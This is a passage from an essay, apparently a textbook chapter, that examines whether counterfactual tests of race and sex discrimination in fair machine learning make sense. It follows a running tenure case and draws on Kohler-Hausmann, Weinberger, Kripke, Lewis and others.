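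## Can race or sex be changed while the rest of a person stays the same?

When we compare Clara with either man, we assume that we can change her sex and keep something else about her the same. With Mike we keep her 12 papers, and with Vincent we keep the talent, field and luck that make up her $U$. Some legal scholars and philosophers deny that we can change race or sex alone, even in imagination. Their objection is that anyone who imagines this change misunderstands what race and sex are, not that we can't observe the other outcome.

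### Kohler-Hausmann's argument

The fullest statement comes from Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who teaches law and sociology at Yale. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, writes mainly about race and argues roughly as follows:

1. The usual test for discrimination treats race like a drug in a medical trial. It compares what happens to a person of one race with what would happen to an otherwise identical person of another.
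2. The test works only if we can change race without changing anything else that matters to the decision.
3. Race isn't a bodily trait. Slavery, immigration law and segregated housing and schools turned skin colour and ancestry into marks of status, and that status affects what a person's other traits mean.
4. Two people of different races can therefore have the same traits on paper, but they are never identical in everything except race.
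5. All a tester can change in isolation is a sign of race, such as a name or skin colour.

The argument that race can't be changed on its own depends mostly on the claim that race affects the meaning of other traits. Suppose a researcher wants to show an employer a Black applicant and a White applicant with equally good schooling, and gives each a high-school diploma. Many American cities neglected the schools in Black neighbourhoods, so the employer may value the two diplomas differently. The researcher could send both applicants to a mostly White school, but the employer may then make assumptions about how the Black applicant got in. An integrated school isn't a neutral choice either in a city that has almost none. Test scores have the same problem, because they reflect surroundings that also differ by race. A researcher can defend any of these designs, but only by explaining how race works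 in that city and what a fair comparison would be.

Kohler-Hausmann compares trying to isolate the effect of race to asking how being Germany rather than Uruguay affects a country's fortunes. To hold everything else constant, we would have to remove the country's history, institutions and language, which would leave nothing German about it to change.

### "White Like Me"

The title refers to a 1984 sketch on the American television show *Saturday Night Live*, in which the comedian Eddie Murphy, who is Black, puts on white makeup and goes around New York as "Mr. White". A shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for free. On a bus, the passengers start a party as soon as the last Black man gets off. A bank lends him 50,000 dollars without asking for identification.

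If Murphy dresses and talks the same way with and without the makeup, then the shopkeeper who charged him for a newspaper as a Black man would have given it to him free as a White man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts this, but denies that it makes the shopkeeper's behaviour discrimination. A shopkeeper who charged only customers with freckles would also be treating people differently because of how they look, but we would think him strange or unkind. We call the first shopkeeper's behaviour discrimination because we know what being Black or White has meant in the United States.

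Her alternative uses an idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who called a concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates. "Bad" only evaluates, but "chivalry" also describes a kind of act, and nobody can use the word properly without knowing something about the society it comes from. For Kohler-Hausmann, discrimination means acting on some aspect of a social category, or reproducing it, in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires an account of what the category consists of and a moral theory of what is fair given that account, and she deliberately leaves both out.

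In one of her examples, a man and a woman apply for a job with the same résumé, wearing the same skirt. If employers prefer the woman, they may or may not have discriminated against the man, even though the skirts are identical. That depends on whether it is fair to expect men and women to dress differently at work.

She also cites the lawsuit over admissions at Harvard. The plaintiffs' expert took an Asian-American man with a 25 per cent chance of admission and calculated that, with all his other characteristics unchanged, his chance would have been over 36 per cent if he were White, over 75 per cent if he were Hispanic and over 95 per cent if he were African-American. Kohler-Hausmann argues that somebody could accept all these numbers and still ask whether Harvard had discriminated against the applicant.

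These examples show that a difference between the two outcomes isn't enough for discrimination, as Castro's Spanish test also suggested. They don't show that the difference is unnecessary. If the shopkeeper gave everyone a free newspaper, Murphy would have no complaint about it, whatever the history of race in America.

### Arrows from sex to its own parts

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the criticism to sex and to causal graphs. Their target is *modularity*, the assumption that each equation in a causal model describes a separate mechanism, so that we can change one and leave the others alone. A simple model of the Berkeley admissions has two equations:

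$$D = f(S), \qquad A = g(S, D).$$

Sex $S$ affects the choice of department $D$, and both affect admission $A$. Modularity lets us replace the equation for $D$ so that every applicant applies to mathematics, then change $S$ in the equation for $A$ to find the direct effect of sex on admission.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that some arrows in such graphs don't stand for causes. A cause and its effect are separate things, and the cause comes first. Hydrogen and oxygen don't cause water in this way, because water consists of them. If we remove a hydrogen ion from a water molecule, we get a hydroxide ion, not water with one feature changed.

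Their main example is religion. Suppose a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Mass on Sunday", and we intervene so that all Catholics go to synagogue on Saturday instead. Modularity implies that Catholicism would still be the same religion and have the same effects on everything else. This is absurd, because going to Mass is part of what being Catholic is.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works the same way. More men than women apply to study mathematics, schools encourage boys towards it, and people associate it with men. If such patterns are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in our society, then the arrow from sex to department connects sex to one of its own parts. In a world where equal numbers of men and women applied to mathematics, being a woman would mean something else. They therefore doubt that we can learn whether Berkeley discriminates in our world from the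 direct effect of sex in that one.

They think sex includes these patterns because discrimination would otherwise be hard to explain. Imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, we would have a reason to protect them, and being steered away would be part of what it is to belong to the group.

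The last step doesn't follow. A virus matters to us because of the illness it causes, but the illness isn't part of the virus. Sex discrimination could likewise be a serious wrong because of the effects of sex in our society, even if those effects aren't part of sex.

The religious example is also about everybody at once. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that one Catholic can stop going to Mass and still be a Catholic. Similarly, one woman can apply to mathematics without changing what it means to be a woman. They reply that individual cases matter here only as evidence about the general categories. That may be true for a researcher with data on thousands of applicants, but not for Clara, who wants to know about her own case.

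### What would have to change?

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue that we have to say what a group is before we suppose that somebody belonged to a different one. They give the example of Nora, a Latina applicant whom a university rejects, and ask whether it would have admitted her if she weren't Latina.

Kasirzadeh and Smart distinguish three views of race. On the biological view, races are natural groups that share ancestry and inherited features. Sceptics think there are no races. Constructivists think that history and power created racial categories, and that these categories are still useful for fighting injustice. If the sceptics are right, nobody has a race to change. If the constructivists are right, Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that we can vary a person's race separately from the purpose of fighting injustice.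 They conclude that counterfactual fairness may need the biological view, which they reject as outdated.

That conclusion is too quick. Citizenship is entirely a human invention, but we can still ask whether a border guard would have let a traveller in if the traveller had been a citizen. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same, which the 2017 definition doesn't require. But they ask how a designer can know which of Nora's features don't depend on race, and this is a real difficulty for that definition.

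They suggest that designers answer several questions before using counterfactuals: what they take race to be and whom they consulted, which features of the person stay fixed and why, and what gets lost when race becomes a variable in a program. The answers could decide Nora's case. A Nora who wasn't Latina might have a different surname, first language or grandparents, and the university might care about only one of these.

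### Causes that nobody can manipulate

An older reason for doubting that race and sex are causes comes from Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin. Their slogan, "no causation without manipulation", meant that a cause must be something an experimenter could in principle apply to a person. Nobody can change an applicant's race on the day of the decision. And since people have their race from birth, nearly everything else about them comes afterwards and may be a result of it.

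The philosopher Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour replied in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, group them with Pearl and Heckman, who think something can be a cause even if practical or ethical obstacles prevent us from intervening on it. On this view, we can define the effect of race by an imagined intervention, whether or not anyone could carry it out. This seems right as far as it goes, since the moon causes tides even though nobody can move it.

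Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that the trouble with imagining a change of race is often that there are too many possible interventions. We could imagine changing an embryo's genes, an adult's appearance, other people's beliefs about that adult, or the racial inequality of the whole society, and these changes would have different results. A job applicant who asks whether race affected last week's rejection presumably isn't asking about a change to the embryo, because the resulting life might never have led to that job.

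The Glymours' reply therefore works against Holland's slogan but leaves Kohler-Hausmann's objection untouched. She also thinks the practical obstacles are beside the point.

### Changing what the decision-maker sees

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that we imagine changing the decision-maker's perception of an applicant's race or sex, rather than the applicant. We can then hold fixed whatever the applicant did before the decision-maker formed that perception. This fits the résumé experiments, in which employers read the same résumé under different names.

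This approach also limits the question to a single encounter. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge, in a passage Kohler-Hausmann quotes, that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". If Clara's committee had taken her for a man when it opened her file, it would still have counted 12 papers. Her comparator under this approach is therefore Mike, and anyone who thinks it should be Vincent needs a different approach.

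Kusner and colleagues use perceived race to defend treating race as a cause. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people don't all perceive race the same way. In their 2024 article, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what exactly a person perceives when they perceive race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a society that believes in witches and recognises them by their pointed hats and warts. An anthropologist shows people there a woman moving her lips and waving a stick. They see a witch casting a spell if she has the hat and warts, and a woman talking to herself if she doesn't. The movements are the same, but the viewers see different actions, not the same action with a different label. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite experiments that suggest something similar about race. In one, people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black.

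A standard study of prosecutors would try to measure

$$E\big[Y(D=b,\, X=x) - Y(D=w,\, X=x)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the decision to charge someone, $D$ is the race the prosecutor perceives ($b$ for Black, $w$ for White), and $X$ is the rest of the file, such as the number of earlier arrests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replace this with

$$E\big[Y(D=b\;\, DX=bx) - Y(D=w\;\, DX=wx)\big].$$

Here $bx$ is a record that the prosecutor reads as a Black defendant's, and $wx$ is the same record read as a White defendant's. There is no comma between the letters, to reflect the view that the prosecutor perceives the race and the record together.

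Suppose the police arrest Black residents once for every ten minor offences and White residents once for every twenty. If a Black defendant and a White defendant each have two arrests, the first has probably committed about 20 offences and the second about 40. If each had instead committed 40 offences, the Black defendant would probably have four arrests and the White defendant two. A prosecutor therefore can't treat defendants with equal arrest records alike and also treat defendants with equal conduct alike.

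Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a 2022 study by Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and White defendants with similar files at similar rates. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. With the invented arrest rates above, equal charging would mean that the Black defendants had done less to deserve being charged. Charging rates can't show whether that is discrimination, because the answer depends on whether prosecutors ought to allow for how the arrests came about.

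This argument is a strong answer to anyone who thinks matching files is purely technical. It weakens the résumé experiments less, because employers still called Emily more often than Lakisha, however we write the formula. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't dispute the moral conclusions people draw from much of this work. They want researchers to admit that those conclusions also depend on a moral claim, in this case that the same résumé deserves the same response.

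### A bundle of separate traits

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks". The sticks include names, dialects and neighbourhoods, and a researcher can change one of them without changing race as a whole.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that this assumes the rest of the bundle works as before when we change one stick. Suppose an employer responds to every hundred applications like this:

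| | Name common among White people | Name common among Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Address in a mostly White area | 10 callbacks | 9 callbacks |
| Address in a mostly Black area | 9 callbacks | 5 callbacks |

Starting from the top left, changing either the name or the address alone reduces callbacks by one, but changing both reduces them by five. A study that varied only the name would measure an effect of one or four callbacks, depending on which addresses it used.

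A statistician would call this an interaction and measure it by varying both traits. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dislike the term because it suggests that each trait has a meaning of its own before the two combine. They compare this to explaining how we read the word "effect" by adding the contribution of "e" to that of "ffect". But the callbacks would be the same under either description, so an experiment like this can't show which is right.

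Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow, who treat race as a bundle of elements, don't explain what belongs in the bundle or why researchers choose some names and not others. For example, Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided Maurice and Jerome because people in a survey didn't recognise them as African-American names, even though African-Americans disproportionately have them. This choice makes sense if names are useful because employers infer race from them, but it is hard to explain if a name is simply a piece of race.

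### Changing a signal

Weinberger's own proposal is that these experiments manipulate a signal. The simplest version has three variables in a row,

$$C \rightarrow S \rightarrow Y,$$

where $C$ is the category, $S$ a signal such as a name, and $Y$ the outcome. We leave $C$ alone and set $S$ to the value it would probably have had if $C$ were different. The applicant's race stays the same, but the employer receives the information that an applicant of another race would have sent.

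Weinberger uses the art market to show that this is compatible with race being a social construct. People pay far more for an original painting than for a forgery that looks almost the same, purely because of how our society values art. We can't turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but we can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Nobody would conclude from this that being an original is just a matter of the label.

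Weinberger also uses one of Kohler-Hausmann's examples against her. She describes a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everybody else steps off the pavement to let them pass. She argues that we wouldn't understand this society by studying the effects of capes. He agrees but says we can still test whether people treat Royals differently on the pavement, by giving a cape and stick to someone who isn't a Royal and seeing whether people step aside. This seems correct, and it shows that a category doesn't have to be biological for a counterfactual test to work.

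Sometimes researchers can block the signal instead of changing it. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. If the racial gap in stops is larger by day, the police are probably using race.

Weinberger acknowledges that this approach has limits. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, both copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many audience members liked the male Clinton less than the real one and wondered why he smiled so much. This might show that Clinton's sex hadn't hurt her, or only that people react differently when a man smiles like that. We could have the man smile less, but then we might also have to change his tone, clothes and jokes. As we make more changes, we end up asking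 how people treat male politicians in general instead of how they would have treated Clinton as a man.

Weinberger also admits that the method can't separate race from class. Because he prefers a model in which the signal is accurate, he accepts that a White applicant rejected by an employer who mistook him for Black might not count as a victim of racial discrimination. If the same rule applied to sex, Andrea, the Italian whom Hans took for a woman, might not count as a victim of sex discrimination.

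The result in Clara's case again depends on a moral choice. Weinberger says that we may hold an applicant's qualifications fixed only if we assume that an employer who relies on them isn't discriminating, which is the assumption Clara disputes.

### Modelling the category and its parts separately

The most recent reply, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* by Mossé and colleagues, accepts that sex and its parts don't belong in the same causal graph. It argues that if names are part of gender, a graph with separate variables for names and gender falsely assumes that we can change one without changing the other.

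One approach uses two causal models. The detailed model contains features such as names and schools, and the simple model contains only the category and the outcome. A rule called an *alignment* specifies which combinations of features count as which value of the category. To change someone's gender in the simple model, we change the corresponding features in the detailed one. The alignment connects gender to these features, so no causal arrow runs between them.

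In the callback table, the size of the effect of race depends on this rule. If race consists only of the name, changing a White applicant's race reduces callbacks by one or four, depending on the address. If it consists of the name and the neighbourhood together, the reduction is five. The second rule also needs a way to classify someone with a name from one column and an address from the other row, or it must leave that person out.

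This approach lets critics see the alignment and challenge it. But the features in the detailed model must still be separable, so someone who thinks a name means something different in each neighbourhood will have the same objection to that model. The method also doesn't determine which alignment to choose. If being a woman includes carrying most of the burden of childcare, changing Clara's sex removes that burden, and her comparator is Vincent. If it doesn't, and we hold the burden fixed, her comparator is again Mike.

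### Does adjusting Clara's record answer the criticism?

Vincent is a mutatis mutandis comparator, so choosing him doesn't require us to pretend that a male Clara would have had the same record. We can ask what the model would predict for someone with Clara's $U$ of 18 if we could vary sex and the motherhood penalty separately.

| | With the six-paper penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
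| Woman | 12 papers | 18 papers |
| Man | 12 papers | 18 papers |

The comparison with Vincent uses only the top-left and bottom-right combinations, the two that the model's society produces. It gives the same answer whether the penalty is an effect of being a mother or part of what being a mother is, so the objection about arrows from sex to its own parts doesn't rule out Vincent as a comparator.

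We need the other two combinations to separate the direct effect of sex from its effect through papers. The path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness relies on them because it changes some features and keeps others as they are. Phenomenal World points out that although such methods count more effects as discriminatory, they still switch race at the top of a diagram and follow the change down each path. They are therefore more vulnerable to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection than the original definition.

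But the comparison with Vincent also keeps Clara's $U$ at 18, which assumes that we can separate the effects of sex on her record from what would have been there anyway. The model treats her field and her co-authors as part of what would have been there anyway. A constructivist could reply that choosing a field and finding people to work with are part of living as a woman in a university.

Suppose women at Clara's university tend to enter a field where people publish quickly, and a man with her talents would have entered one where he published four fewer papers. If we change her field along with her sex, the male Clara has 14 papers and the university denies him tenure. If we keep her field the same, he has 18 and gets tenure.

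We could keep moving things out of $U$. If nothing in Clara's career were independent of sex, abduction would give us nothing to carry over, and the male Clara would just be a typical man. The question about her would become a question about men and women in general, as it did with Clinton. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu haven't shown that we have to go that far, and some of what shapes a career, such as an editor falling ill, probably has little to do with anybody's sex. But they have shown that a modeller who decides what stays in $U$ is making a claim about what sex is, which the publication records can't confirm.

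A tribunal wouldn't always have to settle that claim. If working in the other field reduced a man's output by two papers instead of four, the male Clara would have 16 or 18 papers, and the university would have given him tenure either way.

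## Would the person in the other life still be the same person?

Clara claims that *she* would have got tenure if she had been a man. That is a claim about her only if the man with 18 papers would have been Clara, rather than a different man with the same talent and luck. Holland seems to deny that this is ever possible. In a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, he wrote that a unit's attribute can change only if the unit itself changes and is then "no longer the same unit".

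Holland used "unit" to mean whatever an experimenter treats, such as a patient, a pupil or a plot of land. He compared two explanations of why a woman did well in an exam. The first, "because her teacher coached her", involves comparing two things that could have happened to the same person. The second, "because she is a woman", involves no such comparison, and he took it to mean only that women did better than men on average.

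This would be far too strong as a claim about people. Holland also treats a pupil's earlier test scores as attributes, so a pupil with one more mark would be a different unit, but nobody thinks she would be a different person. Similarly, Clara with 13 papers would have a different entry in the university's records but would still be Clara. Holland's point is about what an experiment can vary. Statistics can't answer the separate question of whether Clara could have been a man.

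### When does the other life begin?

Even if Clara could have been a man, we still need to know from what moment her history would have been different. Saul Kripke noted in *Naming and Necessity*, his January 1970 lectures, that when we ask what might have happened to something, we ordinarily imagine that history went as it did up to some moment and differently from then on. A structural causal model needn't include dates, so a modeller can change Clara's sex without deciding when the change happened.

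| When the other life begins | What stays as it was | Papers as a man |
|---|---|---|
| When the committee opens her file | Her whole career | 12 |
| When her child is born | Her education, field and earlier papers | 18 |
| When Clara is born | Her parents, first home and inborn talents | 18 in her field, 14 in the slower one |
| Before her conception | Her parents, at most | Unknown |

The second row assumes that the whole six-paper penalty comes after the child's birth. The third allows for the slower-publishing field that a man with her talents might have entered.

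If the other life starts to differ from Clara's earlier, it can remove more of the disadvantages she has faced, but it also keeps less of her actual life. It also may not help her case, because the university would have refused a man with 14 papers.

For race, Kusner and colleagues start the counterfactual change before the person's birth. Their definition lets a program use anything that the protected attribute doesn't affect. A mother's race affects her child's race and not the other way round, so a lender could refuse everyone with a Black mother and still pass the test. Kusner and colleagues attribute this problem to the list of protected attributes. They argue that if a person's race is on the list, the mother's race should be too, and so should any other cause of a protected attribute in the causal graph.

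This closes the loophole but changes the question. To ask how the lender would have treated a Black applicant if he had been White, we now have to suppose that his mother was White as well. Her race has causes too, so we have to make the same change to her ancestors, as far back as the model includes them. In the other life, the applicant may have grown up in a different neighbourhood with a different family history, and it is no longer obvious that he is the same person.

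### What the model treats as the person

In a structural causal model, two lives belong to the same person if they have the same background variables. Kusner and colleagues draw this as a double graph, in which the actual and counterfactual lives have separate outcomes but a common $U$. The model carries over only Clara's value of 18.

But Vincent's $U$ is 18 too, so the model can't distinguish him from Clara as a man. It also can't distinguish Clara from any other mother with 12 papers. A more detailed model would have fewer such ties, but two people could still fit the same description.

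It is also unclear what the background variables represent. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) describes one version of the law school model. In it, the modeller predicts each student's grades and LSAT score from race and sex, and treats the differences between the actual and predicted results as the student's background variables.

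Suppose this method predicts an LSAT score of 34 for a student's own group and 38 for another group. She scored 36, two points above the prediction, so the method gives her 40 in the other life. Those two points might come from a good memory, a private tutor or a marking error, and the method carries them over regardless of their source.

Now suppose the modeller adds tutoring to the model, and it predicts 37 for a tutored student from her group. Her background variable falls from +2 to −1, although nothing about her has changed. Her score in the other life also depends on whether she would still have had the tutor.

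Kasirzadeh and Smart similarly point out that one thing can depend counterfactually on another in one causal model but not in a second. A modeller could reasonably reply that $U$ only lists what to hold fixed and was never meant to define a person. But then the model gives us no reason to think that the man with 18 papers would have been Clara.

### Could Clara have been born a man?

Kripke argued that when we describe another possible world, we simply stipulate whom we are talking about. We can point to Nixon and ask what would have happened to him if he had lost the election. Kripke thought philosophers had made this kind of question harder than necessary by writing as if we saw a man losing an election through a telescope and had to work out whether he resembled Nixon enough to be him. On Kripke's view, Clara doesn't need a list of features that would make a man count as her.

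But stipulating a situation doesn't make it possible. Kripke's example is Queen Elizabeth II. We might discover that she was secretly the daughter of Mr and Mrs Truman, but Kripke thought that if she wasn't their daughter, she couldn't have been. The Trumans might have had a girl just like her who became queen, but that girl would have been someone else.

Kripke supports this with an argument about tables made from different blocks of wood, which we can adapt to Clara. Suppose her parents had also had a son, from a different egg and sperm. Clara and the son would be two people. If her parents had had only the son, her absence wouldn't have turned him into Clara.

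Maung (2020) includes "if I had been born the opposite genetic sex" among the suppositions that Kripke's view rules out. The usual reasoning is that a boy would have needed a different sperm. But the argument about the son works only if both children could have existed together. Clara and a boy from the same egg but a different sperm could not both have existed, because the egg could produce only one of them. So the argument doesn't show that this boy wouldn't have been Clara.

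Clara might not have needed a different sperm. Appiah's *But Would That Still Be Me?* (1990) mentions people with two X chromosomes who have male external genitalia because a tumour in the mother released testosterone. Kripke accepts that damage to the fertilised egg he came from could have given him a different body. So even if Clara's origin is essential to her, she could have had a body that people took for a man's. Her employer presumably doesn't know what chromosomes she has. Cooper's *How Might I Have Been?* goes further and rejects the view that an organism's genes or origin are essential to it.

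Race is harder in one way, because people usually assign it by ancestry, and on Kripke's view nobody could have had different parents. But his discussion of royal blood suggests a way round this. The Queen's ancestors might never have come to power, so she could have had the same ancestors without having royal blood. If constructivists are right that history turned some lines of descent into races, a Black applicant's ancestors might likewise have belonged to a different race, or to none.

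But that would usually require a very different society, which Loi and colleagues rule out in their test for discrimination. So to make the applicant White, we would have to change either his society or his ancestors, unless an ancestor could have passed as White.

Whether a person can change sex during their life is a separate question from whether they could have been conceived as the other sex. Kripke draws a similar distinction between whether a wooden table could turn into ice and whether it could have been made of ice in the first place. The transgender workers whom Schilt and Wiswall surveyed show only that the same person can work as a man and later as a woman.

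### Humphrey's counterpart

The philosopher David Lewis denied that the same person exists in both lives, because on his theory every person belongs to only one possible world. "Clara might have been a man" is true if another world contains a man who resembles her closely enough to be her *counterpart*.

Kripke objected to Lewis's theory using the example of Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 US presidential election to Nixon. When Humphrey thinks that he might have won, he is thinking about himself, but on Lewis's theory the winner is someone else. Kripke thought Humphrey would not care whether someone else won in another world, however similar that person was to him.

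Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic"*, answered that Humphrey himself might have won, because what he is like gives him winners as counterparts. Similarly, a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, but he himself is the uncle. Benovsky, in *Alethic modalities, temporal modalities, and representation*, agrees that the objection has a good answer and argues that rival theories face similar worries.

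The parallel between counterparts and comparators is an inference from the work of Kripke and Lewis, who weren't writing about discrimination tests. A counterpart stands in for a person in another possible world, as a comparator stands in for a complainant. Lewis says four things about the counterpart relation are unsettled, and anyone choosing a comparator has to settle the same four.

| What Lewis leaves open | The same choice for Clara |
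|---|---|
| Which similarities count | Papers published, or the talent and luck in $U$ |
| How much each one counts | The weight of papers against teaching, if the university counted both |
| How similar is similar enough | The threshold $\epsilon$ |
| Whether closer candidates exclude others | One nearest man, or the nearest $k$ |

The parallel also helps explain why Vincent can be a better comparator than Mike, although Mike's record is closer to Clara's. Lewis discusses Fred Feldman's remark that a person could have been more like someone else actually is than like their own actual self. To make sense of this, Lewis uses one standard of similarity to decide who counts as the person's counterpart and another to compare what people are like. Likewise, the test that selects Vincent starts with an estimate of what Clara would have been like as a man, which is then used to find a similar record.

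### Should Clara care about Vincent?

Kripke's objection might seem to apply even more strongly to Vincent. He is a real colleague with a career of his own, so one could ask why his tenure should matter to Clara.

Vincent's tenure matters because it is evidence of how the university treats a man with 18 papers. In Lewis's theory, a counterpart's victory is part of what makes it true that Humphrey might have won. Vincent's tenure doesn't help make Clara's claim true in that way. She can use it as evidence without thinking that she and Vincent are the same person, just as a driver can care about a crash test on another car of the same model without thinking that it is her car. The Humphrey objection therefore doesn't rule out real comparators.

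The objection applies better to the man the model constructs from Clara's $U$. The model supports "she would have got tenure" only by showing that a man with a $U$ of 18 would get it. If having that $U$ isn't enough to make him Clara, the calculation is about a man who resembles her. Clara could borrow Lewis's reply and say that her resemblance to that man makes it true that she herself might have got tenure.

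This answers the objection if we can agree on a standard of resemblance, but Lewis doesn't think there is a single correct one. He says that the standard depends on context, and that almost any reasonable statement about what is essential to something tends to create a context in which it is true. Clara's lawyer may be right by one standard that she would have published 18 papers as a man, and the university's lawyer may be right by another that she would have published 12. A looser standard of resemblance lets us talk about Clara as a man, but it doesn't help a court choose between the two lawyers, which is a more serious problem for her than the Humphrey objection.

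### Would it still be me?

When people ask whether they would still be themselves, they may be asking about what is central to their sense of who they are, rather than about origins or possible worlds. Appiah calls this *ethical* identity and separates it from metaphysical identity, which concerns whether someone is the same individual. He grants for the sake of argument that he couldn't have been born a girl. But if a surgeon had accidentally removed his penis in infancy, doctors and parents might have raised him as a girl, and that girl would have been the same individual.

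Appiah still thinks that a sex change would make him a different person in the ethical sense. He recognises that a transsexual person might instead call the person after the change "the real me". But he expects nearly everyone to agree that an African-American woman would still be herself if surgery lightened her skin and changed her hair and lips.

The two cases aren't quite parallel. Appiah himself says that African-American identity depends on descent, which surgery can't change, so the woman in his example hasn't changed race. We can't infer from her case whether she would have been the same person with different ancestors.

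Many people share his view about gender. Aeon's *Would you be the same person if you were a different gender?* reports that almost all students immediately answer no to its title question. If they are right, Clara as a man would have been someone else.

But it would be strange if this decided her complaint. Suppose two mothers each have 12 papers, and the university refuses both under the same rule. They have the same case against the university even if one says that being a woman is central to who she is and the other says it hardly matters to her.

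Kripke's view that nobody could have been born to different parents would lead to a similar oddity. A Catholic could still have grown up as a Protestant, so if a discrimination claim required the same person in both lives, it could succeed for religion and fail for race, even though the employer had treated both complainants the same way.

### Asking about the procedure

Loi and colleagues avoid the problem by asking about similar people. In their example, Frank is Jewish and wants to know whether this affected his chance of getting a job. They ask how the employer would treat people who share his other features, apart from those that being Jewish has affected, rather than how it would treat a non-Jewish Frank. They think our main concern in discrimination is how an employer treats people with relevantly similar characteristics.

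This works well for judging a procedure. We can find out whether a hiring program treats two files differently without deciding whether one person could have had both. Clara doesn't need a theory of personal identity to establish that the university refuses 12 papers and accepts 18.

It fits less well with Loi and colleagues' own definition of discrimination, which is about an individual rather than a kind of person. They still have to decide which of Frank's features his being Jewish has affected, which is the same problem as deciding what belongs in Clara's $U$.

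### Keeping Clara a woman

Bynum and colleagues instead keep the complainant's group the same and ask what else would have had to be different for the person to get another result. One of them, Loftus, had helped write the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness, but here they accept that we may not be able to change a category such as race separately from the rest of a person.

One approach uses *backtracking counterfactuals*, which leave every equation in the model unchanged and vary the background variables that came before the outcome. The analyst decides which of these variables a person could have changed and chooses an *opportunity set*, the features that represent a person's opportunities to get each result.

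In the simplest example, an employer hires anyone who is qualified or belongs to the majority group, so only minority applicants need to be qualified. We can see that this is unfair without imagining that anybody belongs to another group.

In Clara's case, suppose $U$ is the opportunity set and people can change it. With the six-paper penalty, a mother gets tenure only if her $U$ is at least 21, while a father needs only 15. The university therefore fails the test of equal opportunity between mothers and fathers.

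Bynum and colleagues also measure the *effort* someone would need to get a different result. If we measure effort as the shortfall in $U$, Clara needs to go from 18 to 21 and Mike from 12 to 15, so the effort is equal. But suppose motherhood costs a third of a woman's papers instead of a fixed six. Clara would still have 12 papers with a $U$ of 18, but she would now need a $U$ of 22.5, an increase of 4.5 to Mike's three. We can't tell from Clara's file which kind of penalty is real, so this approach also depends on untestable equations.

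Its results also depend on what the analyst counts as opportunity. Bynum and colleagues simulated hiring data with age group as the protected attribute. When they counted a qualification as opportunity and it was unequally distributed between the age groups, even choosing applicants at random failed their test, because the inequality existed before the employer made any decision. By contrast, choosing at random always satisfies the original definition of counterfactual fairness.

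Bynum and colleagues found the same pattern in a sample of 5,000 law students. When the opportunity set included the LSAT score, all four prediction methods, including random prediction and a method designed to be counterfactually fair, failed the individual version of the test. They conclude that we have to decide which inequalities are morally acceptable before we can find a fair program.

Backtracking changes $U$, which the earlier method kept fixed to represent Clara. If her talent and luck make her who she is, changing them could also turn her into someone else. Kripke's view gives her a good answer for anything that happened after her birth, since a Clara with better co-authors would still be Clara. But she can't use it to find out whether she would have got tenure as a man. To show that requiring a $U$ of 21 is unfair, she still has to compare herself with the fathers, who need only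 15.
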